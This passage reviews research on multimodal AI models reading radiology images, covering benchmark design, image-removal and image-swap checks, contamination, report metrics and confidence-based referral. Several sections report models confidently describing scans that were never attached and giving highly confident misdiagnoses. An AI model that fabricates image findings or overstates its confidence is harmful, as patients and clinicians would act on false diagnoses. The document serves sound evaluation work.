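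The likely reason is that the model had to find the important slices itself, among 163 in a typical hospital case. Six of the eight models did as well or better when the researchers gave them only one slice in five. GPT-4o's answers also became erratic. Seeing the whole scan instead of key images raised its score on 31% of cases and lowered it on 36%.

So a test with one well-chosen image probably overstates how well these models would perform on a complete CT or MRI study. The size of the effect is less certain, because Wu and colleagues converted the scans to compressed video with one fixed brightness window, which discards detail that a radiologist would have. Current models also accept far more images than those of 2025, so researchers should repeat the experiment with them.

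### Teaching cases and hospital cases

When given key images, three of the four commercial models scored lower on hospital cases than on teaching cases. o3's score fell the most, from 1.14 to 0.79. This matters because many studies use teaching collections, which are public and convenient.

One possible explanation is that the models had already seen the Eurorad cases, which have been online for years, during training. Wu and colleagues didn't test for this. Another possible explanation is that the hospital histories were in Chinese. When they translated the histories into English and ran all ten models again, every model's score fell. The translation probably lost some information, but the result makes it hard to attribute the commercial models' lower scores to the Chinese text.

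In the table, all four commercial models scored slightly higher on the hospital cases than on the teaching cases when given only the history, which was about twice as long for hospital cases. They did worse on hospital cases only when the images were included. Hospital cases had a median of two key images and teaching cases had six, so the models had less visual information. Teaching cases also tend to show a disease in its classic form, while hospital patients often have several problems at once or borderline findings.

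Several Chinese open-weight models instead scored higher on hospital cases than on teaching cases. InternVL3-78B scored 0.48 on the teaching cases, less than half of o3's score, but 0.75 on the hospital cases, close to o3's 0.79. A hospital that compared the two models on teaching cases alone would have greatly overestimated the difference between them on real patients.

### What the clinical history adds

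On the Chinese hospital cases, o3 scored 0.59 with the history alone and 0.79 with key images added, so it achieved about three-quarters of its score without any image.

An older experiment at University Hospital Aachen measured the reverse, what a patient's history adds to an image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (January 2026) tested seven models between December 2024 and March 2025, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. It used 180 images, 60 each from X-ray, CT and MRI. Two radiologists chose the single picture from each study that showed the disease most clearly. Accuracy ranged from 8.1% for LLaVA-1.6 to 29.2% for Gemini 2.0, with GPT-4o at 23.3%. In 74% of all answers, the model described a finding that wasn't in the image.

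Those percentages combine two rounds. In one, the models received only the image, and in the other they also received the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Adding these details raised average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. Part of the gain is legitimate, because radiologists use the history too. But the models often explained their diagnoses by citing the symptoms, without mentioning any specific feature of the image, so the higher score doesn't show that they interpreted the image better.

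In RadLE v1 neither the models nor the radiologists had a history, so both might have scored higher with one.

The models in the Aachen study scored lowest on MRI (13.9%) and highest on CT (20.7%), whereas most models in RadLE v1 did best on MRI. The two studies give no reason to think that general-purpose models are consistently better at one type of scan. The choice of cases within each type may well affect scores more than the type of scan does.

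### Rare diseases and longer reasoning

When given key images from the teaching cases, all ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones, even though they had probably seen fewer examples of the rare ones. o3, for example, averaged 1.26 on rare diseases and 1.04 on common ones. A rare disease with a striking appearance may be easier to recognise than a common one that looks like many others, especially if textbooks and websites reproduce the same classic pictures.

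Results on the hospital cases were less consistent. Given only the history, seven of the ten models did better on common diseases. With key images, the models split evenly, and all four commercial models did better on rare diseases. Only 31 cases were rare, so a few of them could have changed the result. Either way, the rarity of a test's cases is a poor guide to how hard the test is for a model.

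Longer reasoning helps, but perhaps not by much. When Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, it scored 25%, 25% and 26%, while average time per case rose from 10 seconds to 66. On the 679 radiology cases in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5's mean score rose from 0.95 with minimal reasoning to 1.10 with medium reasoning, a gain of about 16% that is too large to be due to chance.

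These results are compatible. A 16% relative gain on a score of 25% is four percentage points, or two cases out of 50, which is too small for RadLE v1 to detect. The starting settings also differed, since "minimal" is less reasoning than "low". A modest gain makes sense, because more reasoning won't reveal a faint fracture line that the model hasn't picked up from the image.

Wu and colleagues found that o3, a reasoning model, scored 1.14 on teaching cases with key images, while GPT-4o, which isn't one, scored 0.81. On hospital cases the gap narrowed, with o3 scoring 0.79 and GPT-4o 0.77. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain even the larger gap.

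Model rankings also differ between benchmarks, so one league table is not enough to choose a model. On the 679 cases, GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 1.10 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00, while on RadLE v1 Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored nearly twice as much as GPT-5.

### Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions

GPT-5 seems to do much better when it can choose from a list of answers. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions about images of the brain and spine. Expert neuroradiologists got 91.5% right, Gemini 2.5 about 70% and GPT-5 about 68%. GPT-5's score is more than double its score on RadLE v1, though the cases differ as well as the format. The newer models did better than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and about as well as trainees.

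Yes-or-no questions most closely resemble what a triage product does. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes a test on 10,675 chest X-rays from a public dataset, 22% of which showed a pneumothorax. In October and November 2025, researchers in İzmir asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to answer 1 if a pneumothorax was "present or strongly suspected" and 0 if it was absent.

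All three models correctly ruled out pneumothorax in more than 90% of the patients who didn't have one, as a triage product should. But they detected between 16% and 36% of pneumothoraces, depending on the model and the size of the pneumothorax, whereas commercial products detect about 95%. Even among large pneumothoraces, which are the easiest to see and often the most urgent, no model detected more than 36%.

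Gemini 2 Pro had the highest accuracy, 79%. A program that always answered 0 would have scored 78%.

Gemini's results give only weak support to the paper's suggestion that such models could still help to confirm a suspected pneumothorax because they produce few false positives. Its accuracy and its specificity of 95% imply a sensitivity of roughly a quarter, so only a little over half of its positive results in this test were correct. In a hospital where 2% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, fewer than one in ten of its positive results would be correct.

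The test may understate what general-purpose models can do, because newer models exist and a one-character answer allows no visible reasoning. The paper also cites an earlier study by Ostrovsky, in which ChatGPT reached a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89% in 200 patients. Those results are far better, but a model with that sensitivity would still miss almost a quarter of collapsed lungs.

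Newer models had very uneven results in a test on bone tumours. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) used 3,646 X-rays, half of which showed a tumour. The researchers gave each model one X-ray at a time, with the patient's age and sex, and asked whether there was a lesion and whether it was benign or malignant. They ran the models between December 2025 and March 2026.

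| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Malignant tumours labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 92% | 80% | 29% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82% | 53% | 68% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 20% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62% | 53% | 58% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 51% | 85% |

GPT-5.2's 80% accuracy on bone X-rays is much stronger evidence of ability than Gemini 2 Pro's 79% on pneumothorax. Half of the bone X-rays showed a tumour, so a program that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. GPT-5.2 can clearly tell many abnormal bones from normal ones, but relying on it would still be dangerous because it missed 31% of the tumours and labelled only 29% of the malignant ones as malignant.

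Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly every tumour only because it answered "yes" to nearly every X-ray, including 96% of the normal ones. In the pneumothorax study, the Claude and Gemini models instead answered "no" far too often. The studies differ in model versions, prompts and diseases, so it's impossible to tell which of these caused the difference in results.

A chatbot that answers only yes or no has no threshold that a hospital can adjust, and its balance between missed disease and false alarms may shift when the wording of the question or the version of the model changes. A hospital would have to remeasure sensitivity and specificity after every such change.

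### The newest models

The RadLE v1 result for Gemini 3.0 Pro is now a year old, and GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 seem to have no published scores on those 50 cases. Studies from autumn 2026 tested their close predecessors and relatives, but mostly on tasks other than naming a disease from a difficult scan.

*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can detect that two scans of the same brain are misaligned. The task checks image processing and requires careful looking, but no diagnosis. With two types of MRI image, GPT-6 Astra was right 91% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 76%, while MedGemma 1.5 scored 50%, no better than chance.

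Showing the models one aligned and one misaligned pair as examples raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 96% and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's from 65% to 91%. The pneumothorax and bone-tumour studies gave the models no examples, so the same models might score higher on those tasks with a better prompt.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) compared six general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks from many areas of computer vision. In the "medical understanding" category, which includes chest X-rays, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0, Claude Fable 5 79.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.3. The listed human score is only 45.5, whereas radiologists scored 83% on RadLE v1. The category therefore probably measures something quite different from what radiologists do well, and GPT-6 Astra's score is not evidence that it would outperform them.

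The localisation results are more informative because the model has to give a specific location in the image. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 on three-dimensional scans, ahead of the reference model's 59.4. On two-dimensional medical images it scored 61.5, well behind the reference model's 81.8. Rasheed and colleagues show GPT-6 Astra correctly outlining the pancreas on an abdominal CT, a skill the 2025 models would have needed to use whole scans well. But finding an organ is much easier than finding a small tumour inside it.

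Recent models still do much worse on difficult findings. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.90 for bleeding on head CT but only 0.64 for pancreatic cancer on CT. Fresh blood is usually bright on a head CT, while an early pancreatic tumour can look almost the same as the tissue around it.

Outside radiology, a dermatologist's small test shows that late-2026 models can still do badly on medical images. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 photographs of 200 biopsy-confirmed skin lesions to classify among six possible diagnoses. Each model got about 42% right. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had fine-tuned for about twenty minutes, got 62%.

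The most recent hospital figures come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Sage-Med* (November 2026), which reports that GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 51% on 13 private benchmarks supplied by 14 hospitals and other institutions. This average isn't comparable with Gemini 3.0 Pro's 51% on RadLE v1, because the cases are different and the Shanghai benchmarks include other kinds of medical data besides radiology. The matching scores therefore don't show that models failed to improve over the year, and the Shanghai average doesn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Sol would name the right disease on a difficult CT.

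## Whether a score shows that the model read the image

A model can give the right diagnosis without using the image. If a question describes a 70-year-old smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, lung cancer is a reasonable guess before anyone looks at the X-ray. The answer options can contain hints too, and the model may have seen the question and its answer during training. On Wu and colleagues' hospital cases, o3 earned about three-quarters of its score from the history alone.

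A doctor who asks about a scan already has the history and needs to know what the image adds. An evaluator can find out how much a model gets from the image by varying one part of the test at a time and checking whether its answers change.

### Taking the image away

The simplest check is to ask the same questions again without the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, did this with multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case history with one or more images, which include skin photographs and microscope slides as well as scans. Clinicians also picked out 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer from the text alone. These have five options each, so guessing would score 20%.

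| Accuracy with images / without | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% / 83% | 81% / 68% | 66% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% / 75% | 80% / 65% | 67% / 37% |
| o3 | 85% / 83% | 81% / 67% | 62% / 38% |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 69% | 67% / 37% | 46% / 3% |

The JAMA scores are poor evidence that the models read the images, since GPT-5 lost only four points without them. Even on the 175 questions, three of the models scored almost twice the rate expected from guessing when given no image. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3%, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when the scan is missing, but the test counted it as an error.

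Many models answer questions about an image without mentioning that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, slides and skin photographs, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. A patient whose upload fails may therefore get an alarming diagnosis.

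When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That figure is not adjusted for guessing. One of the six, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by flipping a coin without them. Results also varied widely around the average. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options, Gemini 3 Pro got 78% right with images and 38% without, so it kept only about half of its accuracy.

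ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which can't accept images, on the benchmark's public training questions. On questions held back from training, it beat every general-purpose model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore get a top score on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. This doesn't prove that other models ignore the X-rays, because they weren't trained on the benchmark's patterns in this way. MedGemma beat radiology residents on 200 of these questions, scoring 83.8%, but this is weak evidence that it reads X-rays better than they do.

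The wording of the test also affects the score. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. An evaluator who announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can score from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. On a set of microscopy questions, the models' scores fell from 62–69% to 15–23%. But if three models guessed at random among five options, the method would still delete about half the questions. The cleaned set is useful for ranking the models, the only use the researchers recommend, but it doesn't show how much of the original score came from the images.

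### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Removing the image has a further weakness as a test, because the resulting accuracy can depend on the mix of cases. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues showed this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026). They replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat and asked whether a given finding was present. Three vision-language models that had used the real X-rays now said "no" whenever they answered. Their accuracy was therefore the share of the questions they answered whose correct answer was "no".

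This makes it hard to interpret *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), which used Italian medical questions. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 27.9% of its accuracy when given blank images, while the other three models lost 2.4% to 8.5%. GPT-4o may have relied more on the images, or it may have refused to answer more often without them, as it did in the Microsoft test.

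A better check is to keep the question and swap in another patient's X-ray. For example, if a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether there is fluid around the lungs, it should still answer "yes" if the new patient also has fluid (a same-label swap) and change to "no" if the new patient doesn't (an opposite-label swap). A model that ignores the image would give the same answer after either swap.

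Lotfinia and colleagues ran both swaps on eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five were vision-language models. Two were language models that received only the question, and RAD-DINO was an image classifier that received only the X-ray. The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

- 452 asked about a finding that was present and that a radiologist had marked on the X-ray.
- 1,400 asked about findings that were present in some patients and absent in others, in nearly equal numbers.
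- 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a deliberate error, described the X-ray.

The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the X-ray. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| System | Group | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed by same-label swap | Correct answers changed by opposite-label swap | Balanced accuracy, image needed |
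|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | Uses image | 72% | 18% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Uses image | 69% | 22% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Uses image | 65% | 26% | 48% | 61% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Uses image | 58% | 24% | 54% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Unstable | 47% | 14% | 15% | 49% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Ignores image | 48% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| MedGemma 27B (text only) | Ignores image | 55% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
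| DeepSeek-R1 7B (text only) | Ignores image | 41% | 0% | 0% | 43% |

(RAD-DINO can't judge sentences, so its scores leave out those questions.)

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received every X-ray but answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes had almost nothing to do with the disease. It answered "yes" to only 8% of the questions about findings.

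The four systems that used the image relied on it only partly. A system with no lean towards "yes" or "no" would be right about equally often after either swap. These four were right 74% to 82% of the time after the same-label swap but only 48% to 60% after the opposite-label swap, so the question still influenced their answers. Their use of the image also varied by finding. After the opposite-label swap, they changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed less than 6% on atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue). An evaluator should therefore run the swap separately for each finding that matters.

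Overall accuracy can be misleading. The text-only version of MedGemma, which was given no X-rays, had higher overall accuracy than two of the vision-language models. It scored 92% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes", but only 46% on the 1,400 questions where the answers were more evenly divided.

The researchers also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. A black box of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirrored position, changed 10% to 15%. The marked area mattered, but the test is imprecise because many boxes were inaccurate. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged only 58 to be accurate and the other only 47.

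Two board-certified radiologists answered the same questions about 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. They got 86% and 82% right, while the eight systems got between 50% and 73%. The systems that used the image did worse than the radiologists mainly because they answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the patients who didn't have the finding. When a black box covered the marked area, the radiologists changed 38% and 13% of their correct "yes" answers, and the three vision-language models changed 21% to 28%. Since radiologists often keep their answer when the marked area is hidden, a model that does the same is not necessarily ignoring the X-ray.

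The three radiologists in the study also read 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, and scored 59%, 74% and 81%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes", and the text-only MedGemma scored 84%. A claim that a model outperforms radiologists means little unless the test includes patients without the disease.

The eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from another dataset, CheXpert. Rerunning 100 cases at 512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224 didn't change which model was most affected by the black boxes. But the study didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In a smaller test that did include some of these, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Both models often gave the answer that matched the new image, though much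 less reliably than with the original. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new images were harder to read.

### Changing the answer options

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the options in the 175 questions that need the image. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 38% to 32%, and with images it rose from 66% to 71%. These changes amount to only eight or ten questions, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5 relied on the position of the answer.

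Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The researchers swapped them for options from unrelated questions, which should be easier to rule out. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's score with images rose from 66% to 91%, but its score without images fell from 38% to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. The original options had apparently helped GPT-5 answer without the images, perhaps because it had seen them together before.

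This experiment is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images, since with the same unrelated options it scored 91% with the images and 20% without them. But its score rose from 66% to 91% on the same images, which means that a multiple-choice score depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are. Radiologists in practice do not choose from a list of one right diagnosis and four wrong ones.

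### Asking for a written answer

Asking the model to write its own answer removes the hints in the options. In the tests by Mall and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose the right diagnosis in 77.6% of 13,390 closed questions. In a mock radiology examination, where it had to describe the findings itself, its median score was 44 out of 125 (35%).

Lucky guesses alone can't explain the 43-point difference. If GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the closed questions correctly without guessing, and guessed among four options on the rest, it would score about 77.6%. But the difference doesn't measure only the effect of format, because the two tests contained different cases, and the examination used only abnormal X-rays and gave partial marks. Harrison.ai, which makes a competing model, ran both tests with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off, so neither score shows the best the model could do.

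MedGemma 27B's results on closed questions are a further reason for caution. It chose the right diagnosis 79.3% of the time but scored 51.3% on questions about individual findings, where guessing would give 50%. It may have leaned heavily towards one answer there. Even so, it's hard to see how a model could recognise so many diseases from X-rays while doing no better than chance on the findings, so the wording or answer options of the diagnosis questions probably helped it.

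Banerjee, Bijnens and colleagues (2025), in *The Intention-Execution Disconnect in Medical AI*, tested open-ended work more directly. A radiologist selected and edited 100 realistic chest X-ray tasks, such as listing every tube and line and checking for complications. Only 10% of o3's answers were fully correct. MedGemma 4B, which the researchers chose for its strong results on ReXVQA, produced only 81 answers, and 5% of those were fully correct.

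Those percentages count only answers that got top marks for their plan, their reading of the image and their conclusions. On average, o3 scored 4.2 out of 5 for planning but 2.9 for reading the image, so it usually planned correctly what to look for but then misread the X-ray.

### Grading a written report

Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones, and researchers often use automatic measures that compare a model's report with a radiologist's. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two reports share. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing for other words in between. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and both can be high even when the model's report contradicts the radiologist's. For example, "there is evidence of a pneumothorax" and "there is no evidence of a pneumothorax" have opposite meanings but differ by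 only one word.

RadGraph instead extracts the anatomy and findings from each report, with labels for whether a finding is present or absent, and measures how well they match. Mall and colleagues compare two reports on the same chest X-ray, one by Harrison.Rad 1.5+ (a version that can also consult the company's other models) and one by MedGemma 27B:

| What the radiologist reported | Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | MedGemma 27B |
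|---|---|---|
| Consolidation at the base of the right lung | Found it | Described diffuse changes in both lungs instead |
| Small effusion (fluid) on the right | Reported fluid on both sides | Reported no fluid |
| Old rib fractures on the right | Found them | Called the bones unremarkable |
| **Clinician's verdict** | **Acceptable** | **Unacceptable** |
| BLEU | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.199 | 0.187 |
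| RadGraph | 0.184 | 0.017 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L barely distinguish an acceptable report from a dangerous one. Both reports use standard radiology phrases, and neither closely follows the radiologist's wording. RadGraph ranks them correctly but gives the acceptable report only 0.184 out of 1, because it often fails to match findings that the report and the radiologist word differently. In another of the company's examples, "Cervical spondylosis" correctly summarised a long description of wear in the neck but scored 0 on all three measures.

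Which model ranks first can also depend on the measure. On a large set of chest X-ray reports, CheXOne-Reasoning scored highest on RadGraph, MedGemma 4B scored highest on Harrison.ai's own automatic measure of findings and diagnoses, and Harrison.Rad 1.5+ scored highest when a language model graded the reports. Mall and colleagues consider the language model's grading the most reliable of these measures, but they acknowledge that no automatic measure fully captures the quality of a report. A buyer should ask for radiologists' assessments of at least a sample of reports.

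### Board examinations and questions seen in training

Contamination means a model saw test questions during training, so it may remember the answers instead of working them out. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this. Asadi and colleagues found that just mentioning a benchmark's name raised models' scores, which suggests the models had learned something about that benchmark.

Models are often tested on radiologists' examinations, but many of the questions don't require reading an image. *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026) used the 2022 American in-training examination, which has 42 text-only questions and 64 with images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of the text-only questions correctly but only 64% of those with images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% and 47%. Gemini's overall score of 76% therefore overstates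 its performance on images. The gap doesn't measure image reading exactly, because the image questions may be harder for other reasons.

These questions are also public. In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, Young, Paloka and colleagues checked for contamination in older models by rewriting 63 image questions while keeping the images. Accuracy was 56.1% on the original questions and 49.2% on the rewritten ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that remembered an image and its diagnosis could still answer a reworded question, and 63 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

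The Japanese board examination is a better test, because only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download its questions and the official answers aren't online. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in spring 2025 on the same questions with and without images. Only GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better with the images. The top scorer, o3, got 72% with images and 67% without.

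In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and added the August 2025 examination. They also ran the August 2025 examination with each question given the images from another question.

| Model | All 327 questions: no images | All 327 questions: images | August 2025 (94 questions): no images | August 2025: images | August 2025: wrong images |
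|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 85% | 77% | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 75% | 78% | 80% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 77% | 81% | 80% | 76% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 11 points from the images and did worse with the wrong images than with none, so it was clearly using them. GPT-5.1's gain of three points could be due to chance. The text-only prompts included a note that there were no images. This may have lowered the text-only scores and made the gains look larger, judging by the experiment with GPT-5.1 in *Mirage*.

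Gemini 3 Pro's 88% on the 2025 examination was also higher than the scores of five newly certified radiologists, who averaged 72% on answers they reconstructed three months later, partly from memory. But Gemini scored 77% with no images, so a model can beat the radiologists' average on this examination without being able to read a scan.

The 2025 questions also help check for contamination. Google says Gemini 3 Pro's training knowledge ends in January 2025, and OpenAI says GPT-5.1's ends in September 2024, so neither model should have seen an examination from August 2025. If they had memorised the older questions, they should have done worse on the new ones, but both did better. Gemini 3 Pro's score with images rose from 84% on the older examinations to 88%, and GPT-5.1's rose from 73% to 80%. The new examination may have been easier, but there is no sign that memorised answers explain their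 scores.

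## Confidence, referral to a radiologist and dangerous errors

A model that is right half the time can still be useful if its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones. A hospital could accept the model's most confident answers and send the other cases to a radiologist. Researchers call it abstention when a model gives no answer so that a person takes over.

### Thirty answers out of a hundred

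Suppose two models each diagnose 100 cases and get 50 right. For each model, the hospital accepts the 30 most confident answers and refers the other 70 cases to a radiologist.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 30 accepted answers | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong among the 30 accepted answers | 3 | 15 |
| Right answers among the 70 referred cases | 23 | 35 |
| Share of all 50 errors that referral catches | 94% | 70% |

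Model A is right on 90% of the cases it answers, so its confidence can help the hospital decide which cases to refer to a radiologist. Model B is right on 50%, which is what it would score on 30 cases chosen at random, so its confidence is useless for that decision.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, reports the measure in the last row, the share of errors that fall below the confidence threshold. Model B's figure is 70%, but referring 70% of cases at random would catch as many errors on average, so the figure means little unless the share of cases referred is reported with it.

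Referral also leaves radiologists with 70 cases to read, including 23 that Model A would have got right. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the model answers more cases and makes more mistakes. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off, where coverage is the share of cases the model answers and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model A's risk is 10% at 30% coverage and 50% at 100% coverage.

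Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. If half of its 100 answers were right, a model that gave 50% confidence to all of them would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which to refer. A model that gave 99% confidence to Model A's best 30 answers and 95% to the rest would be very overconfident, yet a hospital that had tested it could set the threshold at 97% and get the same 27 right out of 30. A patient with one answer about one scan has no such test results and can only take "95% sure" at face value.

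### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer with confidence c earns c points, a wrong one loses c, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c(2p − 1).

The expected score is zero at p = 50%, whatever the confidence. With c = 4, an answer that has a 70% chance of being right gains 1.6 points on average, and one with a 30% chance loses 1.6. The rule penalises bluffing but doesn't reward honest reports of moderate confidence. Whenever p is above 50%, the expected score rises with c, so the best policy even at 55% is to claim full confidence.

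In medicine a wrong answer often does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm is k times the benefit, answering has a positive expected benefit only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above k/(k + 1). For k = 9 the threshold is 90%, and Model A's 30 answers, 27 right and 3 wrong, would then have no net benefit, since 27 − 3 × 9 = 0.

Examinations can be much more lenient. On the Spanish examination in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which has four options per question, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least 25%. The model's highest probability among four options can never be lower than 25%, so relying on that probability would mean never leaving a blank. The study therefore sorted the model's answers on seven other examinations into ten groups by confidence, and used each group's actual accuracy to estimate the chance that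 a new answer with similar confidence would be right. A hospital could do the same with its own past cases, if it had enough of them, and set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do.

### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested 16 models on the 200 cases in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam (2026). According to The Decoder, models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earned ten points, a confident wrong one lost ten, and "I don't know" scored zero, so the maximum score was 2,000.

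The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A different model led on each of the laboratory's three indexes:

| What the index measures | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (the main index) | Claude Fable 5 |
| Raw accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Readiness to hand over: reliability of the model's own answers, share of cases it handles alone, and referral of uncertain ones | Muse Spark 1.1 |

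Although Gemini 3 Pro's raw accuracy was close to the radiologists', it scored at least 230 points lower, and most of that gap must come from too much confidence in wrong answers, too little in right ones, or both. The Decoder reports that several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses, and that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

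The main index can hide how dangerous a model is. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 138 right. It scores 10 × (138 − 62) = 760, despite 62 confident misdiagnoses. Another answers only 100 cases, also with full confidence, and gets 88 right. Its score is again 10 × (88 − 12) = 760, but with only 12 confident misdiagnoses. A hospital should ask for the number of wrong answers at each confidence level as well as the total score.

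Like the medical models, the open-weight models answered nearly every case, often wrongly and with medium or high confidence. Medical training evidently does not make models cautious. Newer models are not necessarily more cautious either. Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but also gives more false answers, because it is more confident in them. Meta nearly halved the rate of false answers from Muse Spark 1.1, largely because the model declines more questions. A confidence threshold, like sensitivity, has to be measured again for each new version.

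The laboratory plans to keep adding models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, two of the leaders on the main index, already have successors.

### High confidence in wrong answers

A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests stated confidence on brain MRI, cites earlier audits in which models answered nearly every question and gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97. A hospital that accepted every answer with a confidence above 0.80 would accept many of those errors.

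Other ways to estimate confidence include using the probabilities the model computes for its words, or training a small program to predict when the model will be wrong. *Answer or Defer?* also cites a comparison of nine methods on five vision-language models. The methods differed most among high-confidence answers, which are the ones a clinician would act on. Average calibration over all answers can therefore be good even when confidence estimates for these answers are unreliable.

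Models can also make dangerous errors with high confidence when they explain a finished report to a patient, which is a safer task than reading the scan. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models on text alone. They correctly answered 98.1% of requests for factual clarification, such as what a term means, but did worse on questions that called for interpretation. They rated their confidence as high for most of their safety-critical errors.

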